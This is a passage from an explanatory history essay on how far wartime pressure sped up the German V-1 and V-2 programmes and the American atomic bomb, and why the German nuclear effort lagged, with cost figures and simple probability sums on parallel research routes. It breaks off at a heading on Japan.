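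V-1 production was due to begin in August 1943 but started months late, partly because the Luftwaffe gave priority to fighters and Albert Speer, the armaments minister, preferred the army's rocket. On 22 October a British raid shut down the production line at Fieseler's factory in Kassel. Then the mass-produced missiles began to lose their wings after launch. Manufacturers had switched from riveting to spot-welding, which was quicker, and a new part in the wing was too weak. The manufacturers had to scrap the first 1,400 airframes. Production stopped at the end of November and did not recover until March 1944.

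Allied aircraft were also bombing the launch sites in France, heavily from December onwards. None of the sites they bombed ever fired a V-1, but the Germans built simpler ones that were easier to hide. The Allies attacked only one of these before the V-1 campaign began. Werrell reports that some people believe the air attacks delayed the campaign by at least three months.

Faults in the missile and in the way the factories made it were the main cause of roughly the first three months of the delay. With production stopped until March 1944, the regiment would have had very few usable missiles even if every ramp had been intact, so damage to the ramps cannot explain why the Germans missed the December date. Bombing could account for much of the other three months, although production was still recovering then.

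The Allied landings in Normandy on 6 June determined the final date. Some hours after the troops landed, the regiment received orders to open fire in six days' time, according to *The Flying Bomb*, a chapter of the British official history. At more than half the sites, crews were using the ramps for the first time, and without safety equipment. They launched 19 missiles on the first night, and four reached England. The regiment then spent three days sorting out its equipment before it could begin firing in earnest.

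The war clearly caused some of these delays. In peacetime nobody would have bombed Kassel or the French coast, and the V-1 would not have had to compete with desperately needed fighters. Unreliable autopilots and disintegrating engines are ordinary problems with a new missile. The weak wings are harder to classify, because manufacturers cut corners in peacetime too, though they are more likely to test the result if they have more than four months between the start of production and the first attack.

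### Forced labour

Both V-weapon programs were constantly short of workers, so Germany forced prisoners to do the work. At Peenemünde, the research station on the Baltic coast where the army and air force tested their missiles, the army used foreign workers, prisoners of war and eventually concentration-camp prisoners to build the V-2 rocket and its factory.

In the spring of 1943 a production committee under Speer's ministry recommended using concentration camp prisoners. The managers of the rocket factory willingly took up the suggestion, as did Walter Dornberger, the officer in charge of the rocket programme. By June there was a small concentration camp inside one of the factory's buildings. Postwar accounts often blamed the SS, the Nazi organisation that ran the camps, but Neufeld shows from the programme's own records that the SS did not impose the use of prisoners.

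British bombers attacked Peenemünde on the night of 17 August 1943, and V-2 production moved to the Mittelwerk, an underground factory near Nordhausen in central Germany. Thousands of prisoners from the Dora concentration camp died there in horrible conditions. They built V-1s as well as V-2s, according to The Museum of Flight, an American museum whose own V-1 contains parts from the factory.

V-1 production at the Mittelwerk started in July 1944, after the attacks on London had begun, so forced labour there increased the number of V-1s but did not bring forward their first use. The price of the V-weapons in marks also understates what it took to produce them, because it leaves out the prisoners' suffering.

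### The rocket that took twenty times the effort

The V-2 was the world's first ballistic missile. Its engine drove it upwards for the first part of the flight. It then fell on its target faster than sound, with no warning, and no defence could shoot it down.

The German army began working on rockets in peacetime, around 1930. Its ordnance officers hired the engineer Wernher von Braun in 1932 and set the V-2's range and warhead in 1936. According to Dornberger (1963), the army built its own workshops because no competent company was interested and because it wanted secrecy. The army had been developing rockets for more than a decade when the Luftwaffe approved the V-1, but the V-1 came into use nearly three months before the V-2.

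Before the war began, the army expected to have the V-2 ready in 1943. In September 1939 the army's commander declared the project urgent and demanded the rocket by September 1941. The first successful long flight came in October 1942, and the first V-2s fell on Paris and London in September 1944, three years after the wartime deadline and at least eight months after the peacetime one. The peacetime schedule was probably optimistic too, so the delay doesn't prove that the war slowed the V-2 down, but it does make it hard to argue that the war sped it up by much.

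Dornberger blamed Hitler for the rocket's delay. He said Hitler dreamed in March 1943 that the rocket would never reach England and lost interest in it. *The Army Air Forces in World War II* repeats the story and says this delayed the rocket by two months or more. Neufeld found no sign that the dream had any effect, and only Dornberger's word that it happened. He estimates that fights over priority delayed the rocket by a few months at most, with perhaps a few more because so many weapons shared the top priority. Most of the delay came from the difficulty of the work. Early in 1944 test rockets were still breaking up on the way down, so a higher priority would only have led the factory to produce faulty rockets sooner. *The Long-Range Rocket*, another chapter of the British official history, calls this breakup the premature burst.

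The V-2 also took far more effort to build than the V-1. Air Chief Marshal Roderic Hill, who commanded Britain's air defences, estimated in a despatch published in The London Gazette (1948) that a V-2 took twenty times the productive effort of a V-1, or as much as six or seven fighters, and carried about the same explosive charge.

That comparison is a little unfair to the rocket, because the defences could stop a V-1, and only about one in four reached London. Taking the effort of building one V-1 as the unit, and assuming generously that every V-2 hit the city, the effort for each warhead delivered is:

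V-1: 1 ÷ 0.25 = 4

V-2: 20 ÷ 1 = 20

The rocket was at least five times as expensive on this measure. Hill still found it in some ways the more disturbing of the two, because it was so hard to counter and pointed to worse weapons to come. It had the better future as a technology, but it was a very poor choice for Germany to build in 1944. Neufeld puts its cost at around two billion marks and suggests that it may have shortened the war in the Allies' favour.

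Wartime pressure contributed to this choice. Dornberger defended his budget by warning that other countries were building similar rockets, though he had no good intelligence to support this. After the Luftwaffe's heavy losses over Britain, he began to promote the V-2 as a way to terrorise civilians. Hitler reasonably asked why Germany should build a factory for a weapon that had never flown. By August 1941 he had changed his mind and talked of making hundreds of thousands of rockets a year, which planners calculated would take the country's entire aircraft industry.

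The best chance to choose between the V-1 and the V-2 came on 26 May 1943, when a commission of senior officials watched demonstrations of both at Peenemünde. The V-1 failed. Milch slapped Dornberger on the back and said, "Congratulations! Two-nothing in your favor!" The commission then approved both weapons, and a week later Speer gave the V-2 the highest priority. Neufeld calls the approval of both a non-decision, typical of how the regime settled disputes between rival services.

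The war was only partly responsible for this. The V-2 programme had already grown large in the 1930s, when the Nazi government was rearming with little regard for cost. The war added deadlines, a wish for revenge and a reason not to turn down anyone's proposal. The V-1 may also have been a poor choice. *The Evolution of the Cruise Missile* argues that Germany would have gained more by spending the resources for both V-weapons on jet aircraft or anti-aircraft rockets.

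### How much sooner the V-1 arrived

In 1939, Germany had an engine that needed about two more years of work and a pilotless bomber that had flown in a demonstration, but its air force did not want the bomber.

Technically, Germany might have had a flying bomb slightly earlier than it did. The engine was usable in 1941, but the Luftwaffe had no reason to order the weapon then. If it had placed an order that year and development had taken the same 24 months, the V-1 would have been ready in 1943.

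That reason would probably not have arisen in peacetime. Without the French coast, the Luftwaffe would still have needed a range of 350 miles. The longest-range V-1, which Germany introduced in March 1945, could fly only 220 miles and carried a smaller warhead. If the Luftwaffe had kept its original requirement, it would still have had no acceptable weapon nine months after it first used the V-1. So the war brought the V-1 forward by at least nine months, and possibly by decades if no peacetime government would have bought it. That estimate would be too high if the Luftwaffe had instead lowered its requirement, for example to threaten Paris.

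War alone was not enough to bring a flying bomb into service. General Motors was developing one for the US Army in the same years. In the spring of 1942 two of the bombs each flew for more than an hour and a half, but they steered badly and carried only 500 pounds of explosive. A report in August 1943 estimated that the weapon needed another 18 months of work, and the army cancelled it that November. The Americans had no pulsejet, and they had plenty of bombers, which were more accurate and cost about the same. Germany had a use for a flying bomb that the United States lacked, because it was short of bombers and wanted revenge on a city within range.

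The war's effect on the speed of development after Milch approved the project is less clear. The V-1 took 24 months, which was quick compared with the 44 and 45 months for Germany's two radio-guided anti-ship bombs, also developed during the war. But the V-1 started with a nearly finished engine and needed no radio guidance, so much of the difference may come from its simplicity. Bombing and competition for factories also delayed the programme by perhaps three months. Most of the acceleration came in June 1942, when the Luftwaffe finally decided it wanted the weapon.

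## How money and parallel attempts produced the American atomic bomb

The atomic bomb required a new industry, whereas the main difficulty with the V-1 was finding an air force that wanted it. In 1942 nobody knew which of several possible industries would work, so the American government paid for most of them at once and began building the factories before scientists had finished the research.

### From fission to a decision

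When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases energy and a few neutrons, which can split other nuclei. Physicists soon saw that this chain reaction might supply power if controlled and make a bomb if not. By March 1940 American experiments had shown the main obstacle. The uranium that splits most readily is uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7 per cent of the natural metal. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is chemically identical and weighs almost the same. A magnet can separate the two, but a single machine of the kind available in 1940 would have needed 27,000 years to collect one gram of uranium-235, according to *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling 2010), an official American history.

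American spending on the bomb started small. In October 1939 President Roosevelt set up the Uranium Committee after Albert Einstein warned him, in a letter the refugee physicist Leo Szilard had helped to write, that Germany might be working on a bomb. The committee's first grant, in February 1940, was $6,000 for graphite and uranium to test whether a chain reaction was possible. Enrico Fermi, who led those tests with Szilard, was confident about nuclear power but saw "little likelihood of an atomic bomb".

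In a memorandum written in Birmingham in 1940, two other refugees, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, calculated that a bomb made of nearly pure uranium-235 would need far less of it than physicists had assumed. Nobody had enough of the material to check. That spring the British government set up the MAUD committee to examine the idea, and by July 1941 its members had drafted a report. They thought such a bomb could be ready in about two years and that an existing aircraft could carry it. They chose gaseous diffusion as the method for obtaining the uranium-235 and dismissed the alternatives.

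American reviewers were much less hopeful. In May 1941 a National Academy of Sciences committee under the physicist Arthur Compton expected a bomb at some indefinite date, certainly not before 1945. A second review in July gave no assurance of any immediate use. Vannevar Bush needed to know whether uranium would matter in the coming war, and he now also had a more optimistic British plan. He took it to Roosevelt in October without waiting for a third review. Compton delivered that review on 6 November. It broadly confirmed the British physics and put the cost of separating the uranium at $50-100 million.

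When Roosevelt approved the work in January 1942, two groups of physicists agreed that a bomb should work in theory, but no one had yet produced a chain reaction or proven a way to separate uranium isotopes in quantity. The separation plants eventually cost about a billion dollars, ten to twenty times the estimate.

### Several routes at once

By the spring of 1942 there were four candidate methods for producing fissile material, the uranium-235 or plutonium from which a bomb gets its energy. Three separated uranium-235 from the heavier uranium-238. The electromagnetic method uses a magnet to bend a beam of uranium atoms, and the paths of the lighter atoms bend more. Gaseous diffusion pumps uranium gas through porous barriers, which the lighter atoms pass slightly more easily. The centrifuge spins the gas so that the heavier atoms drift outwards. The fourth method used a reactor, then called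 a pile, to turn uranium-238 into plutonium, a new element that the chemist Glenn Seaborg had identified at Berkeley in February 1941. Because plutonium is a different element from uranium, chemists could extract it without separating isotopes.

In May Bush told James Conant to get recommendations on every approach, regardless of cost. Conant's committee could not choose among the four approaches, and on 23 May it recommended pursuing all of them as fast as possible. The OSRD, which by Gross and Sampat's count had placed roughly 100 fission contracts, then began handing the work to the army.

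The project's first army commander was cautious and put off buying a site in Tennessee that the scientists wanted at once. In September the army replaced him with Leslie Groves, an engineer who had overseen the building of the Pentagon. Groves got the site within two days. In October he gave the physicists in Chicago a week to settle on a reactor design, telling them a wrong decision was better than none. He thought time mattered more than money, so he wanted them to pursue more than one design if none stood out.

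Groves dropped the centrifuge in November because test machines kept breaking apart from vibration. The other three routes went straight to full-scale plants without pilot plants, although the diffusion team had not yet produced any uranium-235 and no reactor had ever run. DuPont, the chemical company Groves wanted for the plutonium plant, thought mass production by 1945 was possible but unlikely. On 1 December 1942, Groves told it to start design and construction. The next day, Fermi's reactor, in a racket court under a Chicago sports stand, produced the first self-sustaining chain reaction, at a power of half a watt.

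Fermi's result was reassuring but came a day too late to affect the order. On 28 December Roosevelt approved the full-scale plants on the basis of a report that listed $500 million of spending and suggested that bombs might be ready in the first half of 1945.

### What an extra route buys

Suppose a government has three routes to fissile material, each with a 40 per cent chance of working by a deadline. Each then has a 60 per cent chance of failing. If the routes are independent, so that the failure of one does not make the failure of another more likely, the chance that all three fail is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22 per cent. So:

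chance that at least one succeeds = 1 − 0.6³ = 78 per cent

The second route raises the chance from 40 to 64 per cent, and the third raises it to 78. A fourth would add less than nine percentage points.

Trying the routes together also saves time. Suppose each attempt takes two and a half years, about the time from Roosevelt's approval of the plants to the first test of a bomb. A government that tries all three at once has its 78 per cent chance of success after two and a half years, while trying them one after another would take seven and a half years to give the same chance.

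The price is paying for routes that turn out to be unnecessary. A government working in sequence always pays for the first route, pays for the second only if the first fails, and pays for the third only if both have failed:

expected number of routes in sequence = 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 = 1.96

In parallel, it pays for all three attempts, which in this example raises the budget by about 50 per cent but can save up to five years. Few peacetime ministries would accept that trade, but it looks cheap to a government that believes Germany may build the bomb first.

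Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, finds that backing more approaches is worthwhile when the benefits are large and each approach is unlikely to succeed. Both conditions held for the bomb in 1942. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, written for the US Air Force, argues that the case is clearest when prototypes are cheap compared with the final system. The Manhattan Project did not meet that condition. A government following Nelson's advice would have built several cheap prototypes and then one expensive plant, but Groves could not wait for prototypes, so he built several expensive plants.

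It is also doubtful that the routes were independent. They competed for the same engineers, building workers and scarce materials, and they all relied on the same untested physics. Suppose the three routes share one condition that has an 80 per cent chance of holding, and that if it holds each route has a 50 per cent chance. Each route still has a 40 per cent chance overall, as before, but:

chance that at least one succeeds = 0.8 × (1 − 0.5³) = 70 per cent

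If the shared condition has only a 50 per cent chance of being met, and each route then has an 80 per cent chance of working, the overall chance of success falls to 50 per cent and the extra routes add very little. One such shared setback came in July 1943, when the bomb's designers warned that it would need three times as much fissile material as they had estimated, which made every plant under construction too small.

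### Building before the answers were in

Groves told the contractors for the electromagnetic plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, that its first section had to run by 1 July 1943. Builders broke ground in February, a month before engineers settled the design. Copper was scarce, so the army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the US Treasury for the magnet windings. When the first section started up that autumn, tanks leaked, welds failed and the magnets short-circuited. Groves shut it down in December. The second section did little better, and the first four did not run together until April 1944, four months late. A pilot plant would probably have exposed many of these faults more cheaply, but building one would also have taken time.

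Gaseous diffusion was a bigger gamble. In September 1943 work began on a building half a mile long to house barriers that nobody yet knew how to make. Groves had already lowered his expectations. The diffusion plant would now raise the share of uranium-235 only part of the way, and the electromagnetic plant would finish the enrichment. By mid-1944 even the British, who had first championed the method, had given up on it, but workable barriers arrived that winter.

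The project also benefited from a method that the Uranium Committee had rejected in 1940. This was thermal diffusion, which separates uranium between a hot wall and a cold one. Its inventor, Philip Abelson, continued working on it with money from the navy, which Roosevelt had excluded from the bomb project. In April 1944 J. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico, told Groves that Abelson's process could supply slightly enriched uranium. Groves gave a contractor 90 days to build a plant with 21 times as many columns as Abelson's. This may be the best argument in the bomb's history for independent attempts, because thermal diffusion survived only because the navy funded it separately.

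The plutonium plant at Hanford, in Washington State, came closer to normal engineering practice. DuPont insisted on first building a small reactor and separation works at Oak Ridge, only months ahead of the main plant. There it found that one chemical step would not work, in time to change it at Hanford. DuPont also added spare fuel tubes to the Hanford reactors, which some physicists thought too cautious. In September 1944 the first reactor started up, lost power within hours and stopped the next day because a fission product was absorbing neutrons. The spare tubes let the operators add enough fuel to overcome the absorption, and Los Alamos received its first plutonium from Hanford in February 1945.

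Lenfle (2011), in *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*, uses the project as a case of problems that planners cannot predict. The reactor fault fits that description well. Nobody in 1942 could have estimated its probability, as the 40 per cent example requires, but spare capacity helped anyway. Experienced managers react with distaste when they hear how the project ran, according to a paper by Lenfle and a colleague quoted in Acquisition Talk's *The Manhattan Project did not follow so-called "best practices" for management* (2020).

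The costs in this table run to the end of 1945 and come from Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*.

| Route | Position in late November 1942 | Contribution by August 1945 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic | Had produced samples; approved | Final enrichment of the uranium | $478 million |
| Gaseous diffusion | Had produced nothing; approved | Partly enriched uranium | $512 million |
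| Reactor and plutonium | No reactor had run; approved | All the plutonium | $390 million |
| Thermal diffusion | Outside the project | Slightly enriched uranium | $16 million |
| Centrifuge | Cancelled | None | Not listed |

The three uranium plants each fell short, so the project got its uranium by running them in combination, with the weaker methods feeding the stronger one. Money spent on a disappointing route was therefore not necessarily wasted, as it would be in the simple arithmetic, which treats each route as a separate bet that wins or loses. But the plants also came to depend on each other, so a breakdown in the electromagnetic plant would have left the other two with nowhere to send their product.

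In hindsight, the plutonium route alone would have given the United States a bomb in July 1945. The billion dollars spent on uranium produced a second kind of bomb and gave the program an alternative if plutonium failed. In the summer of 1944, having that alternative seemed well worth the expense.

### Los Alamos changes course

Oppenheimer's laboratory, which opened in the spring of 1943, also worked on two weapon designs in parallel. Most of the design effort went into the simpler one, the gun method, which the staff hoped to use for both uranium and plutonium. A small group worked on the other, implosion, with low priority. Late in 1943 the mathematician John von Neumann convinced Oppenheimer that implosion was more promising than it seemed, and Oppenheimer assigned more people to it.

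Seaborg had warned that plutonium from a reactor might contain a form of the element that would spoil the gun method. Measurements on plutonium from the small Oak Ridge reactor confirmed this, and on 17 July 1944 Los Alamos abandoned the plutonium gun. Hanford's first reactor was almost complete and spending had reached $100 million a month, but there was no reliable design for a bomb that could use its plutonium.

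Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory that same month. He created one division to design the implosion bomb and another for its explosive parts, and put the naval officer William Parsons in charge of overall construction and delivery. Conant brought in scientists from Chicago and Oak Ridge, hired every civilian machinist he could find and arranged for soldiers to fill out the workforce. Some of the Chicago scientists were available because their research mattered less once the plants were under construction. A rocket team from the California Institute of Technology helped with purchasing and components.

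Money alone could not have rescued the plutonium bomb so quickly. The laboratory had already been studying implosion for more than a year. If it had closed the implosion group to concentrate on the gun design it favoured, it would probably not have had a plutonium bomb in the summer of 1945.

On 7 August 1944 Groves gave General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, a new timetable. He was fairly sure of having a uranium bomb by 1 August 1945, and thought implosion bombs might be ready in the second quarter of that year if the experiments went well. The first implosion bomb was tested slightly later than that, on 16 July 1945, in the New Mexico desert. This test, called Trinity, was the first explosion of an atomic bomb, and it released nearly four times as much energy as the laboratory's theorists had forecast that spring.

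The test used the plutonium design because there was real doubt that it would work. Oppenheimer's staff trusted the uranium design enough to skip a test, so the first full trial of that bomb was the attack on Hiroshima on 6 August, five days after Groves's date. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki on 9 August used the plutonium design. Together the two bombs killed more than 100,000 people.

### Where the money went

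The project had cost $1.89 billion by the end of 1945, according to Brookings figures taken from the official history of the Atomic Energy Commission. Gosling gives about $2.2 billion by the end of the war, but his figure probably includes another year, since Statista puts the total from August 1942 to the end of 1946 at $2.19 billion.

Wellerstein calculates in *The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013) that about 80 per cent of the money went on the plants that produced fissile material and only 4 per cent on Los Alamos. Adding the separate budget for research and development brings the research share to just under 8 per cent, roughly a tenth of the production share. Nearly three-quarters of the total went on building and equipping sites rather than running them, although the official historians do not explain how they separated the two costs. Oppenheimer told Congress in 1945 that "if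 there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb".

The project spent $27 million, about 1 per cent of its total spending, on plants to make heavy water in case graphite did not work in the Hanford reactors. Graphite worked, and the project barely used the heavy water.

Spending by year is harder to establish. A plan drawn up before Groves took over set spending for 1943 at about $85-90 million. By mid-1944 the project was spending more than that every month. Brookings identifies 1944 as the peak year but says nobody appears to know what each site cost in each year.

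The project's 130,000 workers were nearly one American in a thousand. That has to be roughly the number employed at one time, because people left so quickly. Wellerstein's Nuclear Secrecy Blog (2013) puts average turnover among construction workers at Oak Ridge at 17 per cent, apparently per month, which would mean replacing the equivalent of that whole workforce about every six months. Los Alamos employed a couple of thousand people at most. Oak Ridge used about 0.9 per cent of the electricity generated in the United States, according to power records compiled by Cameron Reed and cited by Wellerstein, which is far below the popular figure of one-seventh that Gosling repeats.

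The project cost more than three times as much as everything the OSRD spent, but it was under 1 per cent of what the United States spent on the war. By the Brookings figures, American tanks cost about three times as much as the bomb. A government spending on that scale could afford to lose a billion dollars on a plant that might not work. Secrecy also helped, because Groves did not have to defend an empty half-mile-long building to the public or most of Congress.

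### How much time the money bought

The expected date of the bomb moved later as people learned more. In July 1941 the MAUD committee's estimate pointed to the middle of 1943. In March 1942 Bush told Roosevelt that 1944 was possible, and by that December he was hoping for the first half of 1945. Even with all the money spent, the bomb was not ready until 1945, the earliest year that Compton's committee had thought possible in the most pessimistic of the forecasts.

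The money helped the programme produce a bomb by 1945, which Compton's committee had given only as the earliest possible date. A cheaper programme would have had to choose among the methods of producing fissile material. If it had followed the MAUD committee and backed gaseous diffusion alone, it would probably have had no bomb in the summer of 1945, when the American diffusion plant was still making only partly enriched uranium. If it had chosen plutonium, it would have depended on implosion working. A peacetime programme would also have tested pilot plants before building full-scale ones, and each failed route could have added years.

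The number of years the war saved depends mostly on whether a peacetime government would have paid for the bomb at all. Fermi would probably have built his reactor anyway, since he wanted to show that a chain reaction could produce power, and universities and private foundations were already supporting such work in 1939 and 1940. The reactor needed only a few hundred tons of graphite and some uranium. It seems much less likely that Congress would have funded three unproven industries at once. Without the war, the bomb would probably have arrived at least several years later.

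### When the fear of a German bomb had gone

Fear of Germany got the work started and justified its haste. That fear lasted until late 1944, when Alsos, an American intelligence mission following the Allied armies through Europe, found that the Germans were nowhere near building a bomb. The American project continued and expanded. That winter Groves proposed another diffusion plant and another electromagnetic section, both due in February 1946, for the war against Japan.

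As early as August 1944, when Groves briefed Marshall, both men accepted that Germany might surrender before any bomb was ready and that Japan would then be the target. Many planners expected the war in the Pacific to last until the summer of 1946. Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project*, a reprinted encyclopedia article, warns against treating the project as one continuous response to Hitler. It dates a distinct change of direction to late 1942, when the project moved from research to building weapons, and says that officials sometimes played down this change because fear of the Nazis was easier to justify than what came later.

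Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team in early 1944, took the original reason for building the bomb literally. In a 1989 interview (Nuclear Museum, *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*), he said he had agonised for months in 1939 before agreeing to work on a bomb, having persuaded himself that Britain needed one to deter Hitler from using his.

Two things undermined that reasoning. In March 1944, over dinner, Rotblat heard Groves remark that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an ally. Rotblat reported the remark about forty years later in an article, reprinted in part in *Rotblat Account*, and admitted that he might not have the exact words. Then in October James Chadwick, the head of the British team, told him of intelligence that Germany was not working on a bomb, and Rotblat asked to leave.

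When Joseph Rotblat asked to leave the project, security officers at Los Alamos produced a thick file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. They conceded that the file was worthless but made him agree not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. In *Retrospective*, an obituary in the journal *Science*, Holdren calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds.

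One resignation among so many scientists suggests that the loss of the original reason had little effect. It is weaker evidence of what the others believed, because Rotblat was forbidden to explain why he left and so his example could not influence them. He later described why others had stayed. Some wanted to see whether the theory was right, and some thought the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan. Others agreed with him but feared for their careers. He thought most were content to let other people decide how to use their work.

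In June 1945 a group in Chicago under the physicist James Franck urged the government to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited area before attacking Japan. Oppenheimer, Fermi and two other scientific advisers replied that no demonstration would make Japan surrender. By then people were arguing about how to use the bomb, and few questioned whether to finish it.

The timing of the spending made stopping less attractive. Costs had peaked in mid-1944, so by the time Germany dropped out of the race the government had paid for most of the plants and could expect a weapon within a year. Cancelling would have saved relatively little and left officials to explain what they had spent. The United States was also still at war with Japan, so it is impossible to say whether the project would have stopped if Japan had surrendered first. Rotblat's experience suggests that a large weapons programme can continue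 after its original reason is gone if the people in charge have another.

Groves was still in a hurry after Germany surrendered. Wellerstein recounts that after the Trinity test, ten weeks later, Oppenheimer suggested taking the uranium from the first bomb and using it to make several of the other type. Groves refused because he wanted the bomb ready as soon as possible.

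## Why other atomic programmes were slower

Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union also had scientists working on uranium during the Second World War. All three countries started from the same published physics as the United States and were in far more danger, but none was close to a bomb when the fighting ended. If wartime pressure were enough to speed up a weapon, they should have moved at least as fast.

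### Germany's early start

German scientists approached their government about fission twice in April 1939, five months before the war. A letter from a physicist in Göttingen led to an official conference in Berlin, and Paul Harteck, a chemist in Hamburg, wrote to the War Office about the prospect of very powerful explosives, as Reed (2020) recounts in *Piles of piles*. The army took control that September, before the American Uranium Committee first met on 21 October. It later took over the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physics in Berlin, put its own physicist, Kurt Diebner, in charge and brought in Werner Heisenberg, a Nobel laureate, to work out the theory.

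Heisenberg reported that winter that a reactor was feasible and that nearly pure uranium-235 would make an explosive far stronger than any existing one. According to Walker (2005) in *Eine Waffenschmiede?*, Heisenberg's colleague Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker added in July 1940 that a reactor could produce a second bomb material. The German army therefore knew in outline about both routes the Americans later took, but it did little to pursue either. A few dozen scientists experimented with separating uranium isotopes and building model reactors.

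In late 1941 the German advance on Moscow stalled. On 5 December Erich Schumann, the army's head of research, told the institutes that uranium work was justified only if it was certain to produce something usable in the foreseeable future. The army then cut its funding and handed the project to a civilian agency.

By Reed's account, Heisenberg told Albert Speer, the armaments minister, at a meeting on 6 June 1942 that Germany could not produce a bomb because it had no way of enriching uranium on a large scale. Speer later recalled hearing that the technical groundwork would take at least two years even with maximum support, according to the Nuclear Museum. He approved some construction, including a bunker for a large reactor, but no bomb programme. Erhard Milch also attended the meeting, and the Luftwaffe approved the V-1 later that month.

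Germany spent an estimated 10 million marks on nuclear research during the whole war, as Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026) report in *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?*. It spent 200 times as much on the V-2.

### Why Germany did not try

The historian Mark Walker thinks the most important factor was how long Germans expected the war to last. New weapons seemed unnecessary while Germany was winning, and once it stopped winning, the army wanted only projects that could affect the outcome. Schumann's letter is good evidence for this, because he wrote it just as hope of a quick victory was fading. *Mark Walker, Hitler's Atomic Bomb* (Reed, 2025), a review of Walker's latest book, notes that the American government made the opposite decision in the same months because it thought a bomb could be decisive if the war went on long enough.

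Both decisions were reasonable. A weapon three or four years away is very useful to a country that expects to still be fighting by then and is in no danger of losing first. Germany did not feel enough pressure to start a long project in 1940, and by 1942 it was too hard-pressed to wait for one.

Germany also had fewer resources. Popp and colleagues test how much this mattered by applying American costs to a German programme. They rule out a uranium bomb, since Oak Ridge alone cost about $1.2 billion. The plutonium route was cheaper. Adding the cost of Hanford to that of Los Alamos, and converting at the 1940 exchange rate, gives:

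(390 + 74) million dollars × 2.5 marks per dollar = 1,160 million marks

That is less than 60 per cent of what Germany spent on the V-2, so it could probably have found the money by giving up the rocket.

Materials would have been harder to find. German industry made about 13.7 tonnes of uranium metal during the war, while the small American reactor at Oak Ridge used 100 tonnes. Germany was also short of heavy water, which its reactors needed to slow down neutrons. Heisenberg's last experiment had 1.4 tonnes of it. The first American heavy-water reactor had 6.3 tonnes and ran at only 0.3 megawatts. A reactor makes about three-quarters of a gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt, so at that power the 6 kilograms for one bomb would take:

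6,000 ÷ (0.75 × 0.3) ≈ 26,700 days, or 73 years

A useful German reactor would have had to be hundreds of times more powerful, and probably underground because of Allied bombing. Bombing disrupted even Germany's small programme. In February 1944 a raid hit the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Chemistry, and in January 1945 Heisenberg's group had to move its largest reactor experiment out of Berlin. The group rebuilt it in a wine cellar in Haigerloch, where American troops found it in April.

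Popp and colleagues conclude that Germany would have had a small chance of building a few plutonium bombs by 1944 if it had started an all-out programme by about mid-1940. But Germany had just defeated France and saw no need for such a programme.

### Mistakes and missing physicists

In January 1941 the physicist Walther Bothe found that graphite absorbed too many neutrons to be useful in a reactor. Germany therefore relied on scarce heavy water, while Fermi built his reactor with graphite. According to a 2026 paper that Reed co-wrote, Bothe's measurement was correct. German graphite contained more impurities than American graphite, so heavy water was a sensible choice. In 2020 Reed had repeated the older explanation that Germany was slower because Bothe had made an error.

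A more serious failure was that nobody in Germany did the calculation that Frisch and Peierls did in Birmingham. Popp and colleagues consider this the most important factor, because without the calculation officials had no basis for approving a large programme. They point to an army report of February 1942 that praises plutonium in its introduction and conclusion, but whose technical chapters, more than a hundred pages long, contain no work on plutonium and nothing on how a bomb would explode.

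Historians disagree about how much this ignorance explains. Paul Lawrence Rose argues that Heisenberg sympathised with the Nazis and failed through scientific incompetence. Walker (1990), in *Heisenberg, Goudsmit and the German Atomic Bomb*, maintains that the Germans knew what they were doing, and he has since argued that nobody in Britain or the United States fully understood bomb physics by the summer of 1942 either. Reed rejects that comparison, and he seems to be right. By the end of 1941 British and American reports had covered the size of the explosion, how to set it off and the risk of it going off too early, while the Germans had nothing comparable.

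Emigration partly explains why the German programme was slower. Nazi laws forced Jewish scientists out of German universities from 1933, and Frisch and Peierls were both refugees. They had learned physics from many of the same teachers as the scientists who stayed. But Germany still had physicists who could have done the calculation. The programme also lost two of Weizsäcker's students, who had been doing most of the theoretical work, when the army drafted them. One of them died in Russia.

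### What the scientists said at Farm Hall

In the 1950s Robert Jungk popularised the idea that the German physicists chose not to build a bomb, and Thomas Powers later argued that Heisenberg deliberately kept the bomb from Hitler. *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project* (Gottstein, 2016) defends a milder version, in which Heisenberg honestly judged that a bomb could not be built during the war and was relieved that this spared him a moral decision.

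The best evidence comes from Farm Hall, an English country house where the British held ten German scientists in 1945 and secretly recorded them. Heisenberg at first refused to believe the news of Hiroshima. German History in Documents and Images' *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall* records that Weizsäcker suggested that evening that they had failed because the physicists, on principle, had not wanted to succeed. Otto Hahn, who had discovered fission, replied that he did not believe it. Weizsäcker also said that all of them had been convinced the bomb could not be finished during the war, which would explain the outcome without any moral refusal. Erich Bagge reminded him that at a meeting in September 1939 Bothe had insisted the work must be done.

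Several German physicists gave practical reasons for their programme's slow progress. Diebner said that officials were interested only in immediate results. Heisenberg said that the physicists would not have had the "moral courage" in 1942 to ask the government for 120,000 workers, and that the state hardly trusted its scientists. Bagge thought that if Germany had spent ten billion marks and failed, every physicist would have been executed. Vannevar Bush, by contrast, could ask Roosevelt for hundreds of millions of dollars without fearing for his life.

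The recordings are strong evidence of how little the scientists knew, because their surprise seems genuine. They are weaker evidence of motive, because the scientists already knew that they had lost and that others would ask why. Walther Gerlach, the last head of the project, warned a colleague not to discuss some things in front of the English. *Werner Heisenberg (1901-1976)* recounts that the physicist Hans Bethe took Heisenberg's ignorance as proof that he had not worked on a bomb. Bethe may well have been right, but Heisenberg's ignorance doesn't show why he had not worked on one. Since nobody in power ever ordered a bomb, we cannot know who would have refused to build one.

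### Japan

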